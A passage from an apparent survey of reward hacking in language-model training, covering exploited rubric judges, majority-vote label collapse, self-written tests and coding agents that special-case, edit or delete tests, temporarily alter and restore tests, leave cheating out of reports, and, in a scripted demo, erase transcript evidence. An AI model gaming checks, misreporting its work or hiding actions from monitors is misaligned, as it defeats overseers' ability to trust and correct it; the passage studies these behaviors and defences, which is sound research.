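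One remedy is to change which criteria count from step to step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) randomly ignores about 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria when calculating the reward. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. According to the paper's analysis, dropping criteria does not change the average direction of the update, so the incentive to exploit a weak criterion remains. But it makes the reward less reliable for an answer whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

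The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on separate benchmarks. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from Claude was 57.4 on science with 50 percent dropout and 50.4 without it. On medicine, the scores were 30.1 and 28.2. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model. Scores still fell with dropout, but more slowly. By step 600, the larger model's science score had dropped 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it.

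Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Since exploitation grows over time, developers can also stop training early, but they can't use the training reward to decide when. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers if it saw only the question. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric describes without seeing it. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward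 kept rising.

A developer can also look for flaws in a rubric before training. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), an attacking model writes an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would pass an answer that also places Paris in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

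The resulting rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one attempt. A version that constructed answers without trying to fool the rubric reached only 72.8 percent, so the search for exploits mattered. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the rubric is fixed once training starts, and the policy may find a flaw that the attacking model missed.

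Fan and Yoon study judges that give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 percent of cases, respectively. So the credit depended only partly on the required content.

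MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer earns the lowest of the three. As a further check, a small model reads only the answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts it should contain. Compared with ordinary GRPO training with a fixed judge, the full system raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points and scores on HealthBench's hard questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points. These gains also reflect the revised rubrics and adjusted weights, so they don't measure the evidence checks alone.

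Another approach gives the judge evidence that the policy never sees. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) generated questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The policy sees only the question, while the judge also reads the source passage and can check claims against it. The policy therefore can't copy from the passage or alter it. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned 71.7 percent of the available points on new questions and improved on four reasoning benchmarks that did not come from the documents. The 71.7 percent is a rubric score, so it doesn't show whether hiding the passage made the reward harder to exploit. Hidden evidence also can't make up for a missing criterion, because the judge can lower the reward for a false claim only if the rubric has a criterion that covers it.

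## Labels, tests and examples the policy makes itself, 2025 to 2026

Developers let policies supply other parts of their own grading. If there is no answer key, developers can use the policy's most common answer instead. A coding policy can write the tests its code must pass, and a judge can consult a store that contains the policy's earlier answers. This saves human work but makes the reward context depend on the policy being trained.

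### Voting for the answer key

When a language model answers the same mathematics question many times, its correct answers agree with one another, while its mistakes often differ. The most common answer is therefore right more often than a single answer. In 2025, several groups turned this into a reward. The policy samples n answers a₁ to aₙ, the most common one becomes the pseudo-label â, and each answer earns

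r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise

Zuo and colleagues called their widely used version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains the policy on the test's own unlabeled questions.

Suppose half of the policy's answers to one question give the same wrong number, 40 percent are right and 10 percent are wrong in other ways. With enough samples, the wrong number will usually become the pseudo-label. Assume that each update doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and keeps the other answers in the same proportion to one another.

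| Updates | Most common wrong answer | Right answer | Other mistakes | Right answer, if training used the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 91.4% |

The average reward equals the share of answers that match the most common one, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.94 while accuracy falls from 40 percent to under 5 percent.

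Sampling more answers doesn't fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that more votes remove errors caused by a small sample, but not errors that occur because the policy itself favors a wrong answer. If a question has two possible answers and the policy is right 40 percent of the time, a single vote gives the wrong label 60 percent of the time. A majority of 11 votes gives it 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Developers generally can't identify such questions without outside information, because firm agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as firm agreement on a right one.

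*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states as a proposition that training on the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. Strictly speaking, the objective's penalty for moving away from the starting policy should keep the probability below 1, but it makes no practical difference at a common weight of λ = 0.001. The best policy multiplies the rewarded answer's odds by e^(1/λ), which at that weight is a number with more than 400 digits.

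Most of this process is drift. A single answer can change the pseudo-label only when the vote is almost tied. With 32 samples and the starting shares in the table, the right and wrong answers tie among the other 31 about 6 percent of the time. The remaining answer then decides the label and gets credit for that influence. After two updates, such ties practically never happen, so training rewards each answer only for matching a label it can't change. The label still follows the policy, because the policy's later answers determine the later labels.

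Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy could exploit the vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. A 0 is rewarded only when 0 is already the most common answer to that question, so a single 0 cannot start the exploit. Presumably, 0 must first become the most common answer to a few questions, and training on those then makes the policy more likely to answer 0 to others.

The same process is useful when the majority is right. If the right answer started at 50 percent and the wrong one at 40, four updates would raise accuracy to 94 percent. The policy would learn to give in one attempt an answer it could previously find only by voting. The benefit depends on how often the majority is right. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

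*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) explains that a wrong majority can still leave some useful signal. Suppose the wrong label has only 15 percent of the answers, the right answer has 10 percent, and the other 75 percent are scattered mistakes. The reward is then wrong for 25 percent of the answers but correctly rejects the other 75 percent. In the earlier example, it was correct for only 10 percent. By the doubling rule, the right answer would still lose ground on that question, so any benefit has to come from what the policy learns for other questions. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, see less value in this effect. They argue that the policy also learns that agreement is rewarded whether or not the answers are correct, which makes it settle too quickly and limits what it learns.

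### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, taking a vote among 32 answers to each problem. On competition problems outside the training sets, the policy's best accuracy was roughly double the original model's, whichever set it trained on. With two of the sets, it essentially matched the best accuracy from training on the true answers.

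The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did in training on true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at 75 percent of the final level reached with true answers, and then collapsed. As it fell, agreement among the answers jumped and the policy's outputs diverged sharply from the original model's. The policy now wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question. Training for more than two passes through MATH, one of the sets that had gone well, led to a similar collapse.

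A policy can collapse in this way and still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because the vote counts only final answers, and all the other samples also ended in 0.

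Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The average share of the most common answer approached 100 percent while accuracy fell from 0.8 percent to zero. Almost none of the pseudo-labels were right at any point. TTRL also lowered the model's accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 percent on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but raised it from 50.7 to 62.3 percent on MATH-500, an easier set of problems.

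Shafayat and colleagues had seen no collapse when they trained their larger model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. It too settled on one answer to nearly every question, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggested that a small set of questions prevents collapse because training has nothing left to reinforce once the answers to each question agree. The later result shows that a small set isn't enough to prevent it. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's majority answers were presumably correct on many questions from the start, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's were correct on almost none.

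### Correcting the vote

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, one of which was to stop training early. They could find a good stopping point using a held-out 1 percent of DAPO with true answers, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their tests.

They also had the original model vote once on every problem and then trained against these stored labels. The labels can't change as the policy learns from them, which stops the drift. Labels that are wrong at the start stay wrong, but training became much more stable, with accuracy comparable to that of continuous voting.

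The remaining remedy was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. The researchers could pick these without knowing the true answers, by choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most. The policy kept improving over three passes and did about as well as one trained on the true answers to all the problems.

Liao and colleagues use outside evidence instead. A verifier model turns the calculation in each answer into a short program, runs it and checks whether the result matches the answer. Answers that pass get extra votes. Suppose five of ten answers share a mistake, four are right, and a verified answer counts as five votes. If one of the five wrong answers and two of the right ones pass, the right answer wins by 12 votes to 9.

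This method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It also worked on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A solver program can check answers to these puzzles. Accuracy on them started at 52.1 percent; plain voting lowered it to 48.6 percent, while verified voting raised it to 78.5 percent.

The verifier makes mistakes too. One small verifier was correct about 73 percent of the time, and giving verified answers extra weight worked better than ignoring all unverified ones. A very weak verifier made the labels less stable than plain voting did. When the policy acted as its own verifier, the gain over voting on AIME 2024 shrank from 5.0 points to 0.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but two other models kept nearly all of their gains.

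Other corrections extract more information from the policy's own answers. Mehrish and Vascon link answers that agree, with stronger links where the reasoning is similar and the policy is confident. They then look for the most tightly connected group. Before confidence is taken into account, n right answers can defeat a larger group of m wrong ones only if their links are stronger by a factor of more than

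(m − 1) / (n − 1)

This factor is about 1.3 for 12 right answers against 15 wrong ones, and about 3.3 for 8 against 24. Confidence lowers the barrier if the policy is more confident when it is right, and raises it if the reverse is true.

Yang and colleagues weight votes by confidence and make smaller updates on questions where nearly all the answers agree. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates where the vote is close. Zhang and colleagues track which candidate answer the model assigns the highest probability at each stage of its reasoning, and favor answers that lead early and consistently. In their data, correct answers showed this pattern much more often than incorrect ones.

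| Correction | Test | Plain voting | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues: check by running code | AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Yang and colleagues: confidence and a penalty for uniform answers | AMC, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 57.2% |
| Mehrish and Vascon: links between answers | Average gain over the untrained model, 42 combinations of model and benchmark | 20.4 points | 21.7 points |
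| Wang and colleagues: caution in close votes | AMC, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues: steadiness of the reasoning | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.8% | 68.2% |

Some of these gains are tiny. The difference in the last row is two questions out of 500. Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 settings, but that count includes two settings where every method collapsed, including the AIME 2025 case. Yang and colleagues' model reached 82.6 percent on AMC when they trained it on the true answers to the same questions, so their correction closed only a small part of the gap to that score.

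Methods that only reweigh the policy's answers can't detect a mistake that the policy makes consistently and confidently. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes further safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote. It concludes that they reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the policy's own answers. Running code and storing the original model's labels both add something that the policy's later answers can't change.

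### Tests that anything can pass

A policy that writes its own tests can influence its reward more directly. If the tests it writes during an attempt determine the reward for that attempt, it can get credit by writing easy tests.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method for training one model to write both programs and tests. Giving a test a reward of 1 if every correct program passes it would discourage tests with wrong expected results, but it would also favor trivial tests. A test that checks almost nothing would get the same reward as a test of the hardest case, and it is easier to write.

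CURE gives a test one point for each incorrect program that fails it, provided every correct program passes. If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each incorrect program that passes.

Suppose the model has written eight versions of a function that reads dates, three of them correct and five incorrect:

| What the test requires | Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | Reward for passing all correct code | CURE reward |
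|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any date at all | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| The right date in an ordinary year | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The right date on February 29 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| A wrong date | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0 | −2 |

The obvious reward can't distinguish the top three tests, while CURE prefers the leap-day test by a wide margin.

The rule comes from an analysis of when a set of written tests can pick out correct code. Let p be the probability that a written test is itself correct. Let a be the probability that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and b the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Assume that correct programs pass all correct tests and fail all incorrect ones. Counting the tests that each program passes will then rank a correct program above an incorrect one, given enough tests, if and only if

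μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b > 0

If 80 percent of the tests are correct, and incorrect programs pass 30 percent of the correct tests and 10 percent of the incorrect ones, μ is 0.54. For trivial tests that every program passes, p and a are both 1, so μ is 0 and adding more of them won't help. The reward for each test estimates its contribution to μ.

To apply the rule, the trainer has to know which programs are correct. CURE checks this with trusted tests that come with each task. It rewards programs only for passing those tests, so the model can't raise the reward for its code by writing easy tests of its own. CURE needs no reference solutions, but the rewards for both roles still depend on tests that the policy doesn't write.

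CURE improved the accuracy of single programs by 5.3 percent for the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Accuracy improved by 9.0 percent when the model chose the best of 16 programs by running its own tests. The trained model also wrote tests that were used to reward another model's code. This worked about as well as training with trusted tests, and the model being rewarded did not write the tests it had to pass.

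### Rewarding each step on its own

In this form, CURE requires trusted tests. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) addresses the harder case, in which a model writes the tests and then earns its reward by writing code that passes them.

Suppose the model's code passes thorough tests half of the time and easy tests 95 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it:

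E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) Σ_{k≥t} r_k]

Here a_t is the action at step t, s_t is the situation in which the model takes it, and r_k is the reward at step k. The test-writing step gets credit for the code's later success. This credit is 0.95 for easy tests and 0.50 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval of the action's likely consequences, rᴬ:

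E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) (r_t + rᴬ_t)]

The overseer might give thorough tests 0.8 and easy ones 0.1. The test-writing step has no immediate reward, so the model now learns to write thorough tests. In the code-writing step, the model is still rewarded for passing the tests, but they have already been written by then.

In the causal diagram, let A₁ be the writing of the tests, T the tests, A₂ the writing of the code and R₂ the reward for passing. The path

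A₁ → T → R₂

gives an ordinary learner a reason to make the tests easy. Under MONA, R₂ no longer counts as a utility for A₁, so the path does not create an incentive. The arrow from T to R₂ remains, since the tests still have to determine whether the code passes.

This protection fails if the overseer waits to see whether the code passes and then approves of whatever led to success. The approval then depends on R₂, so easy tests again raise the reward for the test-writing step, along the longer path A₁ → T → R₂ → rᴬ. The overseer therefore has to judge the tests by what they check. Decoupled approval, by contrast, protects the ratings from tampering by asking the overseer about one action while the agent takes another.

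Besides the coding task, *MONA* reports experiments in two other settings. In one, a language model wrote a redacted summary of a loan application and then decided on the loan using only that summary. The reward favored biased decisions, so the model could gain by hiding sensitive details about the applicant in the summary's wording. In the other, an agent in a simulated grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera, but it could block the camera and push in more boxes. Ordinary training led to these multi-step exploits, and MONA prevented them without needing to detect them.

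MONA's main drawback is that the model can't learn from distant results that the overseer fails to anticipate. Suppose an odd-looking test would catch a rare but serious bug. With ordinary training and a trustworthy final reward, a model could discover the value of such tests by trial and error. A MONA-trained model learns to write them only if the overseer approves of them.

The method thus replaces multi-step reward hacking with possible single-step reward hacking. *MONA* treats this as progress because single-step exploits are easier to address. An overseer who sees an easy test only has to recognize that it is easy. The model also has no reason to develop a plan the overseer can't follow, since such a plan earns no extra approval.

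### Verdicts and examples from memory

A system can also use its past outputs as reward inputs. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, did this when training reward models, which here compare two responses to a question, write a critique and pick the better one. The model judges each pair eight times. Each verdict is −1 if it prefers the first response and +1 if it prefers the second. The system averages these verdicts and adds the average of the labels that it has stored for the same pair during earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new pseudo-label:

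label = sign(average of current verdicts + average of stored labels)

If the current verdicts average −0.2 and the stored labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the new label favors the second response. If the two averages cancel, the label is 0 and the pair has no effect on training.

Stored labels can keep a temporary majority from deciding the label, but they can also preserve an early mistake. If all the stored labels for a pair are wrong, then even if all eight current verdicts are right, they only cancel the stored ones, giving a label of 0. The system needs at least one more round to reach the right label. The memory slows drift but doesn't check the labels against an outside standard, since they all come from the model being trained.

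Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9 on five benchmarks before training, 71.7 after training with plain voting and 72.2 with the memory added. The average rose to 73.5 when Liang and colleagues also rewarded critiques that resembled one another, so the memory accounts for only 0.5 of the 1.8-point gain over plain voting. Training on labeled data gave 72.5.

In a related design, a judge retrieves a few past answers and their scores from a store before it scores a new answer. These examples can improve a judge, as they did when the Qwen Team tested judges that checked coding tasks. But if developers keep adding the policy's answers to the store, the policy can affect which examples the judge reads. The risks described here are inferred from the diagram of a judge, not from experiments.

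Let M be the store. As before, D is the policy's decision, Y its answer, C the judge's context and R the reward. A prime marks a later attempt.

- If the judge retrieves examples that resemble the submitted answer, a policy could use the path D → Y → C → R by wording a weak answer so that it resembles one with a high score. This influence earns credit even if nobody ever adds to the store.
- If answers enter the store before the attempt has been fully scored, for instance between the steps of a long task, the policy can also use the path D → Y → M → C → R. An early answer could then make the judge more lenient toward a later one, and training would reward it for doing so.
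- If answers enter the store only after scoring, they affect only later attempts, through D → Y → M → C′ → R′. When training scores each attempt separately, this is drift.

The judge's standards can drift even if the policy never changes. Suppose a judge accepts a padded answer 20 percent of the time when the example it retrieves is a padded answer that was rejected, and 60 percent of the time when the example is one that was accepted. In each round, the judge draws its examples at random from the previous round's padded answers. If every example in the first round is a rejection, the judge accepts 20 percent of padded answers in that round, 28 percent in the second and 31 percent in the third, and the rate levels off at about 33 percent. The higher acceptance rate also makes training more likely to teach the policy to pad its answers.

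Developers can remove the influence within an attempt by retrieving examples based on the question instead of the answer and leaving the store unchanged until scoring ends. To prevent the drift as well, they can freeze the store or check new entries without using the judge.

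## Agents that can edit what the grader reads, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent can often influence its reward inputs even when nobody asks it to write tests or labels, because it usually works in the same folder as some of the material that determines its score. It can open the test file with the same commands it uses to write its solution.

### From the workspace to the score

At the start of an attempt, the agent receives a task and a workspace, a folder containing the code and usually some tests. It normally works inside a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer called the host. The agent reads files, edits code, runs the tests and submits its work. The surrounding software may save a transcript of the agent's commands and their results, and the agent may have to write a final report.

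| Material | Can the agent change it? | When it affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Yes, as the task requires | Always |
| Visible tests and the script that runs them | Often | If the grader runs the copies in the workspace |
| Saved test logs | Usually | If a judge reads them |
| Transcript | Only a copy kept where the agent works | If a judge reads that copy |
| Final report | Yes, the agent writes it | If a judge reads it |
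| Hidden tests | No | If the grader runs them |
| The host's own record of commands | No | If a judge or program checks it |

An agent can raise its score by editing a file only if it can write to that file and the grader uses the edited copy. Editing a test file has no effect if the grader runs the original, and a false log matters only if a person or program relies on it. The score serves as the reward during training, but most of the studies below tested finished models, so the agents' actions in them did not affect their training.

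### Changing the tests and taking shortcuts

*The Verification Horizon* lists seven behaviors that can help an agent pass without solving the task as intended. Two of them change how the work is graded. The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to look for all seven in attempts by its model Qwen-Turbo at software tasks used for training.

| Behavior | Example | Changes the grading? | Share of attempts |
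|---|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | Weakening an assertion or skipping a test | Yes | 3.7% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changing time limits or which tests run | Yes | 8.3% |
| Visible-test overfitting | Writing special cases for the tests' inputs | No | 30.0% |
| Repository-history mining | Searching old versions of the code for the fix | No | 21.1% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Choosing code by guessing what the grader checks | No | 8.8% |
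| External fix lookup | Searching online for discussions of the fix | No | 7.0% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Downloading the published fix | No | 4.3% |

These figures measure suspicious behavior rather than confirmed cheating. Harness tampering, for example, includes changes to the required versions of other software, which an agent may sometimes make for ordinary reasons. The rates also come from an environment the developers had already partly hardened by removing later changes from the code's history and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it.

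Shortcuts in the solution were much more common than changes to the tests, but most kinds of shortcut weren't associated with higher pass rates. Attempts that overfitted to visible tests passed 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts. Attempts in which the agent looked up a fix online passed 62 percent of the time.

### How often agents use the opportunity

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) is a benchmark that makes cheating easy. The researchers took 154 hard programming-contest problems and gave each agent up to ten minutes in a folder with four files: the problem, a template for the solution, the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could edit all four. The researchers looked for suspicious attempts using judges, a check for edited files and some test cases they had kept hidden. A person then reviewed the attempts these methods flagged.

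Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The researchers tested three commercial agents from 2025: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Behavior | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
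| Partial solution that exploits patterns in the tests, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed test files, clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted test files, clear problems | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Hardcoded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Changed test files, ambiguous problems | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The 0.7 percent for changed test files represents a single attempt. Gemini edited the test script, but its solution was correct and also passed the original script, so the edit didn't affect whether it passed. Gemini deleted test files only after its code had passed, which the researchers attribute to training that teaches the model to clean up after itself.

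Gabor and colleagues later tested newer models in a common set-up and found no clear overall trend in cheating over time. Cheating rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but newer models solve more of the problems honestly, so they may be cheating on harder tasks instead.

An impossible task makes cheating easier to measure, because no honest solution can pass. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, used two kinds. In one, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the other, two tests contradict each other. The score came from running the test file exactly as the agent left it, so deleting the faulty test would have worked in both. The study tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude 5.5:

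| Model | Passed with one wrong test | Passed with contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Sonnet passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, or 22 percent, each time by special-casing its code. One special case can't satisfy two tests that demand different answers to the same question. An agent could still have passed tasks with such conflicting tests by editing the test file, but none did in 240 attempts.

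The agents sometimes changed the tests temporarily. In three runs, Sonnet edited the faulty test so that it would pass, ran the tests and restored the file in its next call. The edits appeared only in the host's record of each command, not in the finished files.

Making the test file read-only would not have stopped the special-casing, because an agent only had to read the file to do it. Agents cheated 55 times across the main study, which also included runs with a warning about monitoring. In 16 of these cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first solution, before running any tests.

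Adding one sentence to the instructions sharply reduced the rate of cheating. On the same 60 tasks with a wrong test, Sonnet cheated 22 times with no added sentence, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times when told that a person would review the work, and once when told not to special-case tests. Its success on ordinary tasks hardly changed. These results come from one model on short, single-function problems, and training that rewarded cheating might weaken the effect.

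### The transcript that Sonnet left alone

In a further test by Ghosh, the software saved the transcript to a file in the workspace, where the agent could access it. The agent also had to write a report and save its test logs. In half of the 40 runs, Sonnet was told in its instructions where the transcript was and that a reviewer would read all three.

Sonnet did not open or edit the transcript in any of the 40 runs, and none of its commands named the folder that held it. This result is compatible with a true tampering rate of up to about 9 percent. Sonnet also had little to hide, because only one of the runs ended in cheating. A better test would use many runs in which the agent had already cheated.

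In a scripted demonstration, a program with no model behind it read an off-limits password file, sent the contents over the network and deleted the evidence from the transcript. A simple keyword-based judge flagged the program when given the host's copy of the transcript, but not when given the edited one. The demonstration shows that an agent could hide its actions this way, but the study's only evidence about whether a model would do so comes from the 40 runs.

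When the agents were asked to say what they had done, they disclosed the special case in their final reports in all 55 instances of cheating. When not asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 instances. The agents were not rewarded for how their reports read. If a judge gave lower scores to reports that mentioned a special case, training would favor reports that left it out.

### Training with a writable grader

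The low rates of test editing don't show what happens when training rewards it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the function that tested their code, though the instructions never suggested doing so. They trained both models with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. Code earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

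Training went through the same three phases in all five repetitions with each model:

- For about the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests. Most failed, because the new tests still made demands that the model's own code couldn't meet.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced them with lines that printed a message and checked nothing. This soon became the most common behavior.

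According to Wu and Tang, the models returned to tampering because they earned too little reward from solving problems honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never resumed tampering, while Llama solved fewer and did resume. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count in each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models resumed tampering. This fits the earlier results on exploited judges, where GRPO reinforced an exploit more strongly when few other attempts in its group succeeded.

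These runs support the earlier calculation for editable tests, which showed that even rare tampering becomes more common once it gets more reward than honest work. They are weaker evidence about commercial systems, because the models are small and tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, whereas the larger agents in the benchmarks rarely did. Wu and Tang also point out that production systems don't normally give a model this kind of access, and that removing it is simpler than any fix to the training method.

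The Qwen Team penalized shortcuts during training. A monitor checked the record of each attempt for known patterns, such as opening the published fix, and lowered the reward when it found one. A separate reviewing agent regularly searched recent attempts for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. On average across three software benchmarks, 38 percent of attempts triggered the monitor after ordinary training, compared with 1.3 percent after monitored training. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40 to 61 percent.

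The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so any shortcut it missed counted as honest work. The monitor mainly targeted agents that looked up answers, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that edit tests.

Anthropic has reported related findings about its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports rare attempts by an earlier version to influence an automated judge, and none in the final model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during the training of a related version, with mainly superficial effects on its behavior.

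### Grading from copies the agent can't reach

Engineers can leave the workspace writable and still protect the score. Ghosh did this for the checks used in the study, in four steps:

1. The agent works in a container with no network access.
2. A program on the host records every command and its result, and adds a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes.
3. The host copies the workspace only after the container has stopped, so the agent can't alter the copy.
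4. The host runs hidden tests on the copy in new containers.

Besides copying the workspace, the grader has to use original tests from elsewhere, because the copy includes any tests the agent edited. The signatures protect the record after the attempt ends. When the researcher removed four entries from one record and adjusted its file list to match, the verification program rejected the record.

Fixed rules applied to the host's record caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, while a judge caught all 55. The rules checked whether the solution contained the tests' values, and many special cases didn't. But in the runs with an editable transcript, only the host's counter detected a network attempt. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the protected record, and that the record can't replace the judge.

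*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the whole score, tracing where each input came from and who could have changed it. The system checks whether the agent could reach something it shouldn't at each stage of an attempt. The stages are setup, the agent's work, the handover of the solution, grading, the collection of the score and the release of results.

The researchers also estimated how much protection a separate grading environment would give, using 178 sets of task files in which agents had cheated.

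| Requirement | Example of a failure | Effect of a separate grading environment |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden material stays hidden | The agent reads the answers | Removes most cases |
| The agent can't change the grader's files | It edits the tests | Removes most cases |
| Only the agreed work reaches the grader | An extra file affects the result | Removes most cases |
| The score comes from the grader | The agent writes its own score | Removes most cases |
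| Errors count as failures | A crashed test counts as a pass | None |
| Nothing leaks between attempts | The agent finds results from an earlier attempt | Some |
| Passing means doing the task | A special case passes a weak test | None |

For the top four requirements, a separate environment would have closed the routes in 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks. Making the task's files read-only would have removed only a third of the cases in which agents could change the grader's files. Running the agent without administrator rights would have removed about half of those cases and about half of the leaks of hidden material.

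### What a transcript leaves out

A task can contain a flaw that an agent never uses. Zheng and colleagues tested whether their system could tell if an agent had exploited a flaw or if the task merely contained one. They chose 60 tasks in which it was impossible to tell from the files alone whether an agent had cheated, and obtained 144 usable runs: 34 honest runs with no exposed flaw, 50 honest runs on flawed tasks and 60 runs that replayed known exploits.

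With evidence from the host, the system's verdicts were 96 percent accurate. It gave no verdict in 18 runs, and counting those as errors would lower its accuracy to 84 percent. It never certified an exploit as a clean run.

A model that read only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was 36 percent accurate, while calling all 144 runs honest would have been 58 percent accurate. The transcript omitted some facts that mattered, such as which files the grader received and where the score came from.

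This seems to conflict with *Truthgate*, where the judges caught every cheat, and *EvilGenie*, where GPT-5 missed no confirmed case on the clear problems. But those judges mostly had to recognize a special case in a short piece of code that they could see. The tasks in *BenchShield* were more varied, and the researchers had selected ones that needed other evidence. A transcript can therefore be enough to reveal a bad solution without showing whether the agent interfered with the grading.

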